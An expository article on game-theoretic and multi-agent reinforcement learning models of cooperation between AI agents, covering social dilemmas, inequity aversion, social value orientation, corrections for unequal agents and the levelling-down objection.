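# Fairness, generosity and reciprocity in game-theoretic models of cooperation between AI agents

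## What a game records and where an ethical notion can enter it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. Economists and biologists use it to explain why people, firms or animals cooperate, and AI researchers now apply it to software agents that trade, negotiate or share resources with one another. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) expect such encounters to become more common and higher-stakes as AI controls more of the world. They propose a game theory suited to advanced AI agents and aimed at cooperation.

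In many of these models, an agent can either cooperate, giving up some of its own payoff to help the others, or defect and not help them. People ordinarily make finer moral distinctions, such as between a fair share and a generous one, or between breaking an agreement with a partner and never having agreed to help. Cooperation can also be bad for outsiders. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that when pricing algorithms cooperate with each other, the result is collusion. What the designer includes in the game determines which of these distinctions the model can express.

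### The giving game

According to *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a game consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and the players' preferences over the outcomes, which the theorist writes as numbers. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player could face.

In the giving game, which the literature calls the donation game, two agents, A and B, each decide whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Neither sees the other's choice before deciding. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

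| | B gives | B does not give |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not give** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B gives, A ends with 2 by giving and 3 by not giving. If B does not give, A ends with −1 by giving and 0 by not giving. Whatever B does, A ends with 1 more by not giving, because giving takes 1 from the giver. Not giving is therefore A's strictly dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so two selfish agents end with 0 each when they could have had 2 each. Mutual refusal is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by changing its own alone. Mutual giving is not an equilibrium because either agent could gain 1 by switching to not giving.

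A game with this conflict is a social dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the conditions using four payoffs: R, the reward when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; T, the temptation of defecting against a cooperator; and S, the sucker's payoff the cooperator gets in that case. In the giving game R = 2, P = 0, T = 3 and S = −1. A social dilemma requires R > P and R > S. It also requires 2R > T + S (here 4 > 2), so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, and either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The giving game has both greed and fear, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Other dilemmas have only one. In the paper's version of Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and defecting against a cooperator gives only 3, so the only reason to defect is fear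 that the partner will. In Chicken the only reason is greed. The label "defect" covers both motives, although most people would judge a refusal to cooperate more gently if it came from fear than if it came from greed.

The numbers in the table are material payoffs: money, points, or whatever reward the environment provides. An agent's choices maximise its utility, which may differ from its material payoff. The terms often cause confusion because game theorists use "payoff" and "utility" interchangeably and, as Thielmann and colleagues stress, don't mean money by either. Utility and material payoff coincide for a selfish agent, and the proof that not giving is dominant holds only for selfish agents.

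Agents can reach a bad outcome even if they are not wholly selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that each provide half of a service, whose overall quality equals that of the worse half. Each agent picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its half. Its utility is the overall quality, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one, or plus 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5. This continues until both choose 0, where each gets 2 and the customer gets nothing.

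### Playing more than once

In a single round of the giving game, neither agent can show gratitude or retaliate, because neither sees the other's move until it is too late to respond. If A and B instead play round after round with no fixed end, their strategies can depend on earlier moves. Assume each agent values a payoff one round away at a fraction γ (the discount factor) of the same payoff now. An agent that plays "grim trigger" gives until someone refuses, then never gives again. If both agents play it, each collects 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that refuses gets 3 once and 0 in every later round. For agents that are still as selfish as in the single round, giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, or γ ≥ 1/3.

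Repetition makes many other arrangements stable as well. The folk theorems show that for sufficiently patient players, nearly every feasible set of payoffs can arise in an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold that player down to. In the giving game that minimum is 0. Suppose A gives in every round and B only in every second round, and each stops for good if the other deviates. A averages 0.5 per round and B averages 2.5. Once γ is above about 0.77, this too is an equilibrium, because A does better with 0.5 than with nothing. Equilibrium analysis alone gives no reason to reject it. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the term equilibrium selection for the general problem of which of the many equilibria a player should play. They also warn that repetition does not always secure cooperation, since cooperation breaks down when the players are impatient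 or its benefit is small, and some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once.

### Agents that learn

The analysis so far assumes players who know the game and can work out its equilibria. Reinforcement learning does without that assumption. An agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, its reward, and over many trials it adjusts its policy (its mapping from observations to actions) so as to raise the discounted sum of its rewards. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

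$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment. In the simplest arrangement they learn independently, and each treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality in which the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. The reward is the material payoff, and it is also the utility unless a designer adds something to it.

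Leibo and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that two-option games miss how cooperation works outside the laboratory, where it belongs to whole policies rather than single choices, comes in degrees, and requires agents to act on partial information about what others are doing. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a game of many steps in a simulated world. To check that a game qualifies, a researcher sorts policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, plays them against each other over long stretches, enters the average results as R, P, T and S, and tests the same inequalities as before.

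Researchers have to judge which policies count as cooperation and which as defection. In Gathering, one of the games in that paper, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. The researchers counted frequent firing as defection, which is a sensible criterion but still one they chose, and policies with intermediate firing rates belong to neither set. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to larger groups by comparing what one more cooperator and one more defector would earn for each possible number of cooperators among the other agents.

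Two sequential dilemmas recur in this literature, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls both standard benchmarks. In Clean Up, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat in a field. Waste slowly fills a body of water elsewhere on the map. As it builds up, fewer apples grow, and past a certain level none do. In the original rules of Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples.

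Commons Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples are again worth 1 each, and they regrow faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Whoever eats the last apple gains 1, but everyone loses the apples that would have grown. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) contrasts the restraint required in Commons Harvest with the labour required in Clean Up.

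The name Commons Harvest covers several sets of rules, which differ in ways that matter for studying punishment. In the 2017 game, an agent can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, with no direct effect on either agent's reward. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the beam imposes a fine. In Mohamed and colleagues' version, the agent that fires loses 1 and the agent it hits loses 50. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a widely used test suite, which adds variants where the apples lie in rooms that one agent, or two together, can defend against the rest.

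Both worlds can represent more than a two-by-two table can. Five agents in Clean Up might take turns cleaning the water, or two might clean for the whole episode while three eat. The group could harvest the same number of apples either way, so total reward would not distinguish the two cases. Perolat and colleagues therefore report four measures of an episode: efficiency (how much reward the group collects), equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality), sustainability (how late in the episode rewards arrive, on average) and peace (how much of the time agents are not in time-out).

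### Four games from the laboratory

Economists who experiment on human subjects instead built small games to study narrower questions. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) describes the standard set.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Because the recipient can neither repay nor retaliate, a selfish player passes nothing. The game therefore measures how much people give when nothing compels or rewards them. The giving game cannot distinguish a small gift from a large one, because the size of its gift is fixed. Researchers usually interpret the amount given in the dictator game as altruism, but Bartoš and Levely note that a dislike of inequality or a wish to comply with a norm could lead to the same transfer.

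In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (Camerer, 1997) describes the game as an instrument for asking responders whether an offer is fair, where answering no means giving up money. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 and deprives the proposer of 8. Neither "cooperate" nor "defect" describes this rejection well, because it destroys the whole joint gain but may also be the only way to stand up for a fair division.

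In the trust game, an investor sends any part of an endowment to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the amount (usually by three), and the trustee chooses how much to return. Sending 1 gives the trustee 3, as in the giving game, but here the trustee decides after receiving the money. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who anticipates this sends nothing. The moral question is whether a trustee who accepts someone's trust owes something in return, and if so how much, perhaps the original 1 or half of the 3. Whether keeping everything is a betrayal depends on more than the final sums.

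In the public goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment and chooses how much of it to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the account by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among all of them, regardless of what each contributed. If four players have 10 each and the factor is 2, each unit contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10, and if everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20. A free rider among three full contributors ends with 25 and leaves them with 15 each. With two players the game reduces to a prisoner's dilemma, as Bartoš and Levely remark. Larger groups and contributions of any size raise the questions of how much of a common burden falls to each member and whether anyone's share shrinks when the others hold back.

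### Five places for a moral notion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, in a 1954 lecture published the next year. He took up John Nash's bargaining problem, in which two parties must agree on one of many possible divisions, and argued that a particular division was the fair one. The moral notion in his work was a rule for choosing among outcomes. A modeller could also put a moral notion into the agent's utility, its strategy, the description of the game, or the data from which the agent learns.

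Utility is the most familiar place for an ethical notion to enter a game. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) defines a social preference as a person's ranking of different allocations of material payoffs to self and others. Camerer gives a simple form, in which player 1's utility is v(x₁) + a·v(x₂). Here x₁ and x₂ are the two players' material payoffs, v is the value of a payoff to the person who gets it, and a is the weight that player 1 puts on player 2. If v is the payoff itself, giving lowers player 1's utility by 1 and raises it by 3a. When a exceeds 1/3, giving is therefore the dominant choice and the dilemma disappears, although the material payoffs are unchanged. With a = 1/2, the utilities are 3 each if both give and 0 each if neither does, while a lone giver has 0.5 and the one who only receives has 2.5. Other social preferences, such as inequity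 aversion, compare the two payoffs rather than just adding them.

The designer of a learning agent must also choose where to add the social term. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish adding it to the reward, which also changes the future rewards the agent learns to predict, from adding it to the policy update, which changes only how strongly the agent reinforces each action.

An ethical notion can instead lie in the strategy, with utility left entirely selfish. Grim trigger is harsh and unforgiving whatever the agent's objective. Tit for tat, under which an agent gives first and then copies the other's last move, is milder. Because the notion can lie in either the utility or the strategy, behaviour is hard to interpret. Two agents that give in every round might be altruists with a above 1/3, or selfish agents playing grim trigger with γ of at least 1/3. The thresholds agree because both equal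 the cost of the gift divided by its value. An observer could tell the two cases apart by announcing a last round, in which the altruists would still give and the selfish agents would not.

The selection rule applies when a game has several equilibria. A convention of equal treatment selects the equilibrium that gives each player 2 over the one that gives 0.5 to one and 2.5 to the other, without changing anyone's utility. A bargaining solution similarly selects among divisions of a gain. A focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that stands out to everyone involved, plays a similar role less formally. The boundary between selection rules and utility is not always sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, on which people comply only if they expect enough others to comply and to expect the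 same of them. On her account, such norms turn a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which the players have to settle on the good equilibrium together.

The wording of a game can also affect behaviour. Standard theory assumes what Camerer calls description invariance, meaning that behaviour should be the same under two descriptions that offer the same choices. He calls a departure from this a framing effect. Experimenters take this possibility seriously enough that they conventionally use neutral wording in the laboratory, as Bartoš and Levely explain. Subjects read about "deducting points" where the researcher has punishment in mind, and about contributions to "account A". An agent that reads its instructions in ordinary language sees what each act is called as well as the payoffs, and a payoff table does not record those names.

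The last place an ethical notion can enter is the training data. The learners in Clean Up begin by acting more or less at random and learn only from rewards inside the game. A language model starts a game with dispositions it has already acquired, chiefly from a vast body of human writing, a good deal of it about sharing, promises and revenge. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) put agents built on such models into Commons Harvest. A developer could also select the data with a moral notion in mind, for example by training on records of people who divide things evenly. An engineer can look up and change the value of *a* in an agent's utility function, but a disposition learned from data has no such parameter, so one has to watch the agent play to find out whether it has that disposition.

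## Fairness as a comparison of what each agent receives

The simplest way to judge whether an outcome is fair is to compare how much each agent received. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave this idea its best-known formula in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) to explain human behaviour in laboratory games. AI researchers later used the same formula in learning agents.

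### One weight for having less, another for having more

An agent with inequity aversion values its own material payoff but loses utility from any gap between itself and the others. If N agents receive material payoffs x₁ to x_N, the utility of agent i is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,\,0)$$

The α term adds up the gaps to agents that have more than i, and the β term adds up the gaps to agents that have less. Dividing by N − 1 turns each sum into an average over the other agents. Hughes and colleagues call the two terms reductionist models of envy and guilt, which are useful labels if they aren't taken as detailed claims about psychology. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1.

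If A expects B to give in the giving game, giving leaves both with 2 and no gap between them. Refusing leaves A with 3 and B with −1, a gap of 4, so A's utility is 3 − 4β. Giving is therefore at least as good for A when 2 ≥ 3 − 4β, or β ≥ 1/4. If A expects B to refuse, refusing leaves both with 0, while giving leaves A with −1 and B with 3, so A's utility is −1 − 4α, which is below 0 for every α. An inequity-averse agent with β of at least 1/4 therefore gives only when it expects the other agent to give, whereas an altruist that puts a weight above 1/3 on the other's payoff gives in both cases.

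If both agents have β above 1/4, greed is gone but fear remains, as in Stag Hunt. Mutual giving and mutual refusal are both equilibria, and A's choice depends on the probability p that B will give. A does best by giving when

$$p \ge \frac{1+4\alpha}{4\alpha+4\beta}$$

With β = 1/2 and α = 0, A will give only if it thinks the other agent is at least 50% likely to give. If α rises to 1, that threshold rises to 83%. A stronger dislike of having less therefore makes mutual giving harder to reach, even between two agents that would both prefer it.

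The α term matters most in the ultimatum game. If a proposer keeps 8 out of 10 and offers 2, a responder who accepts is behind by 6, so the utility of accepting is 2 − 6α. Rejecting leaves both with 0, so the responder rejects when α is above 1/3. A responder with weight α rejects every offer below 10α/(1 + 2α), which is about 3.3 when α = 1 and approaches 5 as α grows. A selfish proposer who knows α offers the least the responder will accept. A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half even without the threat of rejection, because each unit given away lowers the proposer's payoff by 1 but closes the gap by 2.

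This gives the responder a motive for a refusal that looked pointless in terms of material payoff. But the formula uses only final amounts, so the modelled responder would give the same answer if a die had picked the 8–2 split. Real people's answers often depend on who chose the offer and what else was available, as the section on intention discusses. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected that selfishness is the special case α = β = 0, so a model with two free weights can never fit past data worse than selfishness does. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt chose their distribution of weights without formally estimating it. Later estimates have been mixed, and some put β above α.

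### Other ways of comparing

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model in 2000, under the name ERC (equity, reciprocity and competition). In it, an agent cares about its own payoff and its share of the total, and for any given payoff it prefers an equal share, 1/N. The model's predictions are close to Fehr and Schmidt's with two agents but can diverge with three. For example, all three agents might have 5 each, or one might have 5 while the others have 0 and 10. The agent with 5 in both cases has a third of the total each time, so a Bolton–Ockenfels agent in that position is indifferent between them, while a Fehr–Schmidt agent loses 2.5α + 2.5β in the unequal case. Choosing one of these models therefore implicitly answers the moral question of whether an agent should mind inequality between two other parties.

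An agent with a maximin preference has a utility of (1 − m) times its own payoff plus m times the lowest payoff in the group. With two agents, this is the Fehr–Schmidt utility with β = m and α = 0. When the agent is ahead, the lowest payoff is the other's, and putting weight m on it is the same as subtracting m times the gap. When the agent is behind, the lowest payoff is its own, so its utility is just its own payoff. As before, a maximin agent gives to a giver when m is at least 1/4 and never gives to a non-giver. But it accepts 2 out of 10 in the ultimatum game, because 2 for the worst-off party is better than 0, so that game can distinguish maximin from inequity aversion even though the giving game cannot.

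Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, is an angle that expresses a target ratio between others' rewards and one's own. Kevin McKee and colleagues applied it to learning agents in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where they studied how a mix of orientations in one population affects its behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the agent computes θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward) and incurs a penalty of w times the distance between θ and its target. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and a target of 0° means that the agent receives everything.

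Because the angle depends on a ratio, payoffs of 10 and 5 give the same angle as 2 and 1, although the gap is five times larger. The angle can also be ambiguous when payoffs are negative. If one agent receives 1 and the other receives −1, both have an angle of −45°, even though, as Demir and colleagues point out, one may be acting selfishly and the other with great altruism.

### Turning the formula into a learning reward

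Fehr and Schmidt's formula needs one final payoff per agent. In a sequential social dilemma, rewards arrive at different moments. If A eats an apple at one step and B eats one at the next, a step-by-step comparison finds A ahead by 1 and then behind by 1, when for all practical purposes they are level. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by comparing running totals that fade. For every agent j they kept a smoothed reward

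$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

At each step the old total shrinks by the factor γλ (the discount factor times a second constant between 0 and 1) and the new reward comes on top. They then let each agent learn from its own reward minus the two inequity penalties, computed on the smoothed totals in place of final payoffs:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t-e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t-e_j^t,\,0)$$

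Each agent could also see everyone's smoothed reward at every step. The learning algorithm, a standard method that trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward, needed no other change.

The weights no longer have the same effect as in a single round. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, values that Demir and colleagues used later, one apple raises the smoothed reward by 1, then 0.89, then 0.79, and so on, for a total of about 9.2. An agent that is ahead of everybody receives a penalty of β times each of those amounts. At β = 0.05 the penalties for one apple add up to about 0.46, and at roughly β = 0.11 they cancel the apple's whole value. A guilt weight too weak to change anything in the giving game can therefore be strong enough to stop a learning agent from eating. Hughes and colleagues had their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

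The agents trained in groups of five, and the weights on guilt and envy had different effects. In Clean Up, where some agents have to leave the apples to clear the waste, groups in which all five agents had guilt collected a large total harvest, with two agents cleaning consistently. An agent that feels guilty about being ahead soon learns that cleaning closes the gap by creating apples for the others. Envy had no effect in this game, because an envious agent can fine one that eats while others work, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

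In the commons game, Commons Harvest, the pattern reversed. Guilt brought only a small improvement, because the gaps between agents there shift quickly with the positions of the apples and are a poor sign of who is over-harvesting. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. That agent fired the fining beam at agents that pulled ahead by stripping patches, and the others learned restraint. Each hit took 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and the group lost a huge part of its harvest to fines. Guilt avoided these losses but worked only when nearly every agent had it. A guilty agent among selfish ones does the cleaning while they eat, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents quite exploitable.

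They also delayed the inequity signal, so that an agent received the penalty some time after the gap in rewards opened. This removed the benefit of guilt in Clean Up and of envy in Commons Harvest. Their explanation is that a selfish learner has trouble connecting an apple eaten now with a bare field much later, and the penalty gives an early warning at the moment of the offence. The explanation is good, but it implies that part of the success came from prompt feedback rather than fairness, and another well-timed signal of over-harvesting might have worked as well.

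Later runs gave less support to the commons result. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents of the same kind in Commons Harvest with a different learning algorithm. The average total return across eight runs was −1,935. Only the beam can produce a return that low, so agents were firing at one another. The uncertainty around that average is very wide, and group size and algorithm both differ from 2018, so this is not clear evidence that the earlier result fails to replicate. It does suggest that punishment driven by envy can easily lead to repeated retaliation.

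### When the agents start out unequal

Everything so far assumes that agents who behave alike receive equal payoffs. Demir and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma in which they don't. Two prisoners can each cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. Payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. One prisoner has a prior conviction, which adds 5 years to every sentence. The payoff of the prisoner without a conviction is listed first.

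| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First offender cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First offender defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner faces an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since defecting saves one year whatever the other does. But if the first offender cooperates and the repeat offender informs, the first offender serves 3 years and the repeat offender serves 5. Anyone who compares only the raw sentence lengths will conclude that the first offender owes the repeat offender something, even though the first offender was the one exploited.

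With inequity aversion, the problem is worse than a misreading. The repeat offender is behind in every cell, and its defecting always narrows the gap by 3 (from 5 to 2, or from 8 to 5), so envy raises its advantage from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first offender is ahead in every cell, and its cooperating always narrows the gap by 3, so with β above 1/3 it cooperates whatever the repeat offender does. In the only equilibrium, the first offender therefore cooperates and the repeat offender defects, whereas the same two weights in the symmetric giving game produced agents that give only to givers.

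Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. The main one is to rescale. Before comparing agents, place each agent's smoothed reward within that agent's own range:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e_i - \text{low}_i}{\text{high}_i - \text{low}_i}$$

Here low and high are the lowest and highest values that the agent's smoothed reward e has reached so far. In the prison example, each prisoner's worst sentence becomes 0 and best sentence becomes 1. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both, and mutual defection scores 0.33 for both. A defector scores 1 against a cooperator, who scores 0, so the exploiter now appears to be ahead. If the utility keeps the original sentences and only the gaps are rescaled, each prisoner cooperates with a cooperator when β is at least 1 and never cooperates with a defector. This restores the conditional pattern of the giving game.

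A second correction multiplies each agent's α and β by an agent-specific factor, which holds agents with more influence over the environment to a stricter standard. Finally, each agent reads only the scores of the agents it can see, rather than everyone's at every step. For the rest, it uses the most recent estimate that a visible agent can pass on.

To test this, they changed two existing games. In Coins, a red and a blue agent pick up coins, and taking a coin of the other's colour penalises the other agent. In one version, the coins were worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. Learners without any social term took coins of both colours and averaged zero. Learners with ordinary inequity aversion showed some restraint, and those with corrected inequity aversion collected only coins of their own colour.

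The failures of the uncorrected methods were more striking in Commons Harvest, where five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the constant penalty for being behind led the low earners to stop moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. Under social value orientation with a 45° target, the low earners used the beam to remove the high earners, because this brought the rewards closer together. The corrections eliminated both problems, and the group harvested more sustainably.

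Demir and colleagues tested the three corrections only together, and they set the influence factors in advance for each type of agent (4 for low earners and 12 for high earners in Coins, under inequity aversion). The experiments therefore show that the combined corrections work better than raw comparison in these games, but not how much of the gain comes from rescaling.

Rescaling by range is arguably fair in the prison case, provided the extra five years are deserved, or at least aren't the two prisoners' responsibility to correct. The rescaled score then measures how well each prisoner is treated *by the other*. But an agent whose apples are worth 0.5 through no fault of its own also counts as having received its full due when it reaches the top of its low range. Rescaling ignores the original inequality, which some people would say was the real unfairness. Demir and colleagues appeal to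 progressive taxation, but only the influence factor, not rescaling, requires more of those who have more.

The range is also a record of what has happened to an agent, not of what could have happened. Suppose A's smoothed reward has varied between 0 and 10 and now stands at 5, while B, whom others have kept away from the apples, has varied between 0 and 2 and stands at 2. A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. A counts as the one behind, and an envious A has a reason to go after B. An agent that has never had much looks satisfied with little. Demir and colleagues report that the ranges settle quickly during training, which answers a worry about stability but not this one. Rescaling seems a good way of telling cooperators from defectors among unequal agents. As a measure of who has received a fair amount it can go badly wrong. (Some of the bargaining solutions in the next section rescale too, but by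 what each party could gain from an agreement.)

### Comparing outcomes without seeing rewards

All of these methods let agents see one another's rewards, or at least those of nearby agents, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see what the others observed and did during training, but not what they earned. Each agent learned a model of its own reward from its own experience and used that model to estimate what it would have earned in the others' situations. It then used these estimates to compute the usual smoothed totals and inequity penalties.

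They also added a look-ahead term to the smoothed total, which is the future reward that the observing agent would expect in the other's position. The smoothed total alone reflects only past rewards, so an agent that has just spent a while cleaning looks badly off even though apples are about to grow for it.

These are the results for Clean Up with five agents, averaged over eight runs that played no part in tuning:

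| Type of agent | Total return | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, sees true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates others' outcomes, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 251 |
| Altruistic, sees true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The altruists simply add the others' outcomes to their own, and this sum doesn't depend on how the outcomes are distributed. They produced the most but shared it least evenly. Their two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one agent earned nothing for the whole run. In the third row, every agent took about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under a perfectly even split.

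The third row differs from the second in both the estimates and the look-ahead, so the comparison does not show that ignorance of others' rewards makes agents fairer. The look-ahead probably accounts for most of the difference. Adding it about doubled the total return of the estimating agents, which would otherwise have done worse than the agents that saw the true rewards.

A preference for fairness within an episode can still leave the same agents losing out every time. In Escape Room with five agents, three must pull a lever at the same step, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave through the door and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. For every type of agent that learned to escape, including the inequity-averse ones, the same two agents earned 10 and the same three lost 1 in episode after episode. The smoothed reward totals that inequity-averse agents compare restart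 at zero each episode, so they don't reflect who pulled the lever before.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes. When an agent's own return on this record is ahead of the others', its further gains are discounted in proportion to its lead. With this record, inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, and the worst-off agent's return rose from −1 to +1.27 per episode. The total return fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents became willing to take turns but had no means of agreeing whose turn it was. Each pulled on the first step with probability 0.35, more or less independently, and the chance that exactly three out of five do so is only 18%. Giving them one shared record of true returns did not help, because their own estimates were already accurate enough to show who had been giving up reward.

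The method also failed outright in some settings. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a small window, the inequity-averse agents with look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up unless they also had memory. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead had become unreliable because agents were judging positions on parts of the map they knew poorly. An agent that dislikes being ahead will then respond to a lead it doesn't have. In Commons Harvest, the reward estimates were less accurate, and the worst-off agent earned only 0.3 under the most productive inequity-averse setting, compared with 28 when agents were selfish.

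Mohamed and colleagues tested inequity aversion among unequal agents in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Agents that judged others by their own reward model could not see this difference, so all five ended up with nearly the same number of apples, and the two that valued them more had about twice the return. This outcome is equal when measured in apples, unequal in raw reward, and undecided in reward relative to each agent's range. Agents that saw the true rewards did not equalize returns either, so the test can't show that judging others by one's own values does harm.

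### Fairness and altruism in one utility

If altruism gets the work done and inequity aversion spreads it, one might want both. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined them in a formula that economists use for goods that partly replace each other. For two agents it is

$$u = \left(s\,x_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-s)\,x_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

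Here s is the weight on one's own payoff and ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, which gives no extra weight to the smaller payoff. As ρ falls, the smaller payoff counts for more, and as ρ goes to minus infinity only the smaller payoff counts, which is maximin.

Suppose each agent in the giving game starts with 1, so that no payoff is negative, and s = 0.3. With ρ = 1, the agent gives to a non-giver, because it values an outcome of 0 for itself and 4 for the other at 2.8, and refusing at only 1. With ρ = 0.2, the value that Wei and colleagues used in Clean Up, it values the same outcome at about 0.67, so it refuses, but it still gives to a giver. A concern for equality therefore makes the agent's altruism conditional on the other agent giving. This result depends on the starting endowment. Without it, some payoffs are negative, and under the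 rule that Wei and colleagues use for negative payoffs, which values gains and losses separately, the agent with ρ = 0.2 gives to the non-giver too.

Pairs of agents trained in a hard version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts fail. The formula was applied to the returns that followed each action in an episode, not to rewards already collected. With the combined preference, both agents ended up cleaning in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for ordinary inequity aversion. This never happened with selfish agents or with agents trained on the group's average reward. In those pairs, one agent always cleaned and the other always ate. Agents with the combined preference also collected the most apples, at 0.31 per step against 0.18 for the group-reward agents.

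Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings one at a time. When agents put less weight on themselves, they did more cleaning in total, although extreme selflessness made the division of both rewards and work very uneven. Lowering ρ left the total amount of cleaning about the same but divided it more evenly. This is clear evidence that altruism and fairness have separate effects, at least between two agents with the same payoffs. The evidence from the commons game is weaker, because the comparison uses a single random seed and the concern for equality made hardly any difference except at an extreme value.

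### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection to equality. If inequality is bad in itself, then destroying what the better-off have, to nobody's benefit, makes the world better in one respect, which many people find absurd. A Fehr–Schmidt agent may find the result better overall. For example, a responder who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 prefers that both players get nothing rather than that it gets 2 and the proposer gets 8.

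With the fining beam, an envious agent can raise its own utility by making both agents poorer. Suppose it has no apples and the other agent has one, with α = 5 and β = 0. Its utility is −5. If it fires, it loses 1 and the other loses 50, leaving them with −1 and −49. Its utility rises to −1, although the pair has lost 51 in total. Hughes and colleagues observed this motive in isolation in a small test where one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button to destroy the richer one's remaining apples. The envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing by doing so.

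Guilt can also lead agents to level down, although the original theory rules this out because an agent in a single round never gains by throwing away its own payoff as long as β is below 1. The smoothed learning reward removes that protection, since the penalty for one apple recurs step after step. In the example above, a β of about 0.11 was enough to make an apple worthless to an agent that is ahead. This fits what Mohamed and colleagues saw while tuning. Given true rewards and a strong penalty on being ahead, agents in Clean Up stopped eating altogether, which left them perfectly equal but with nothing.

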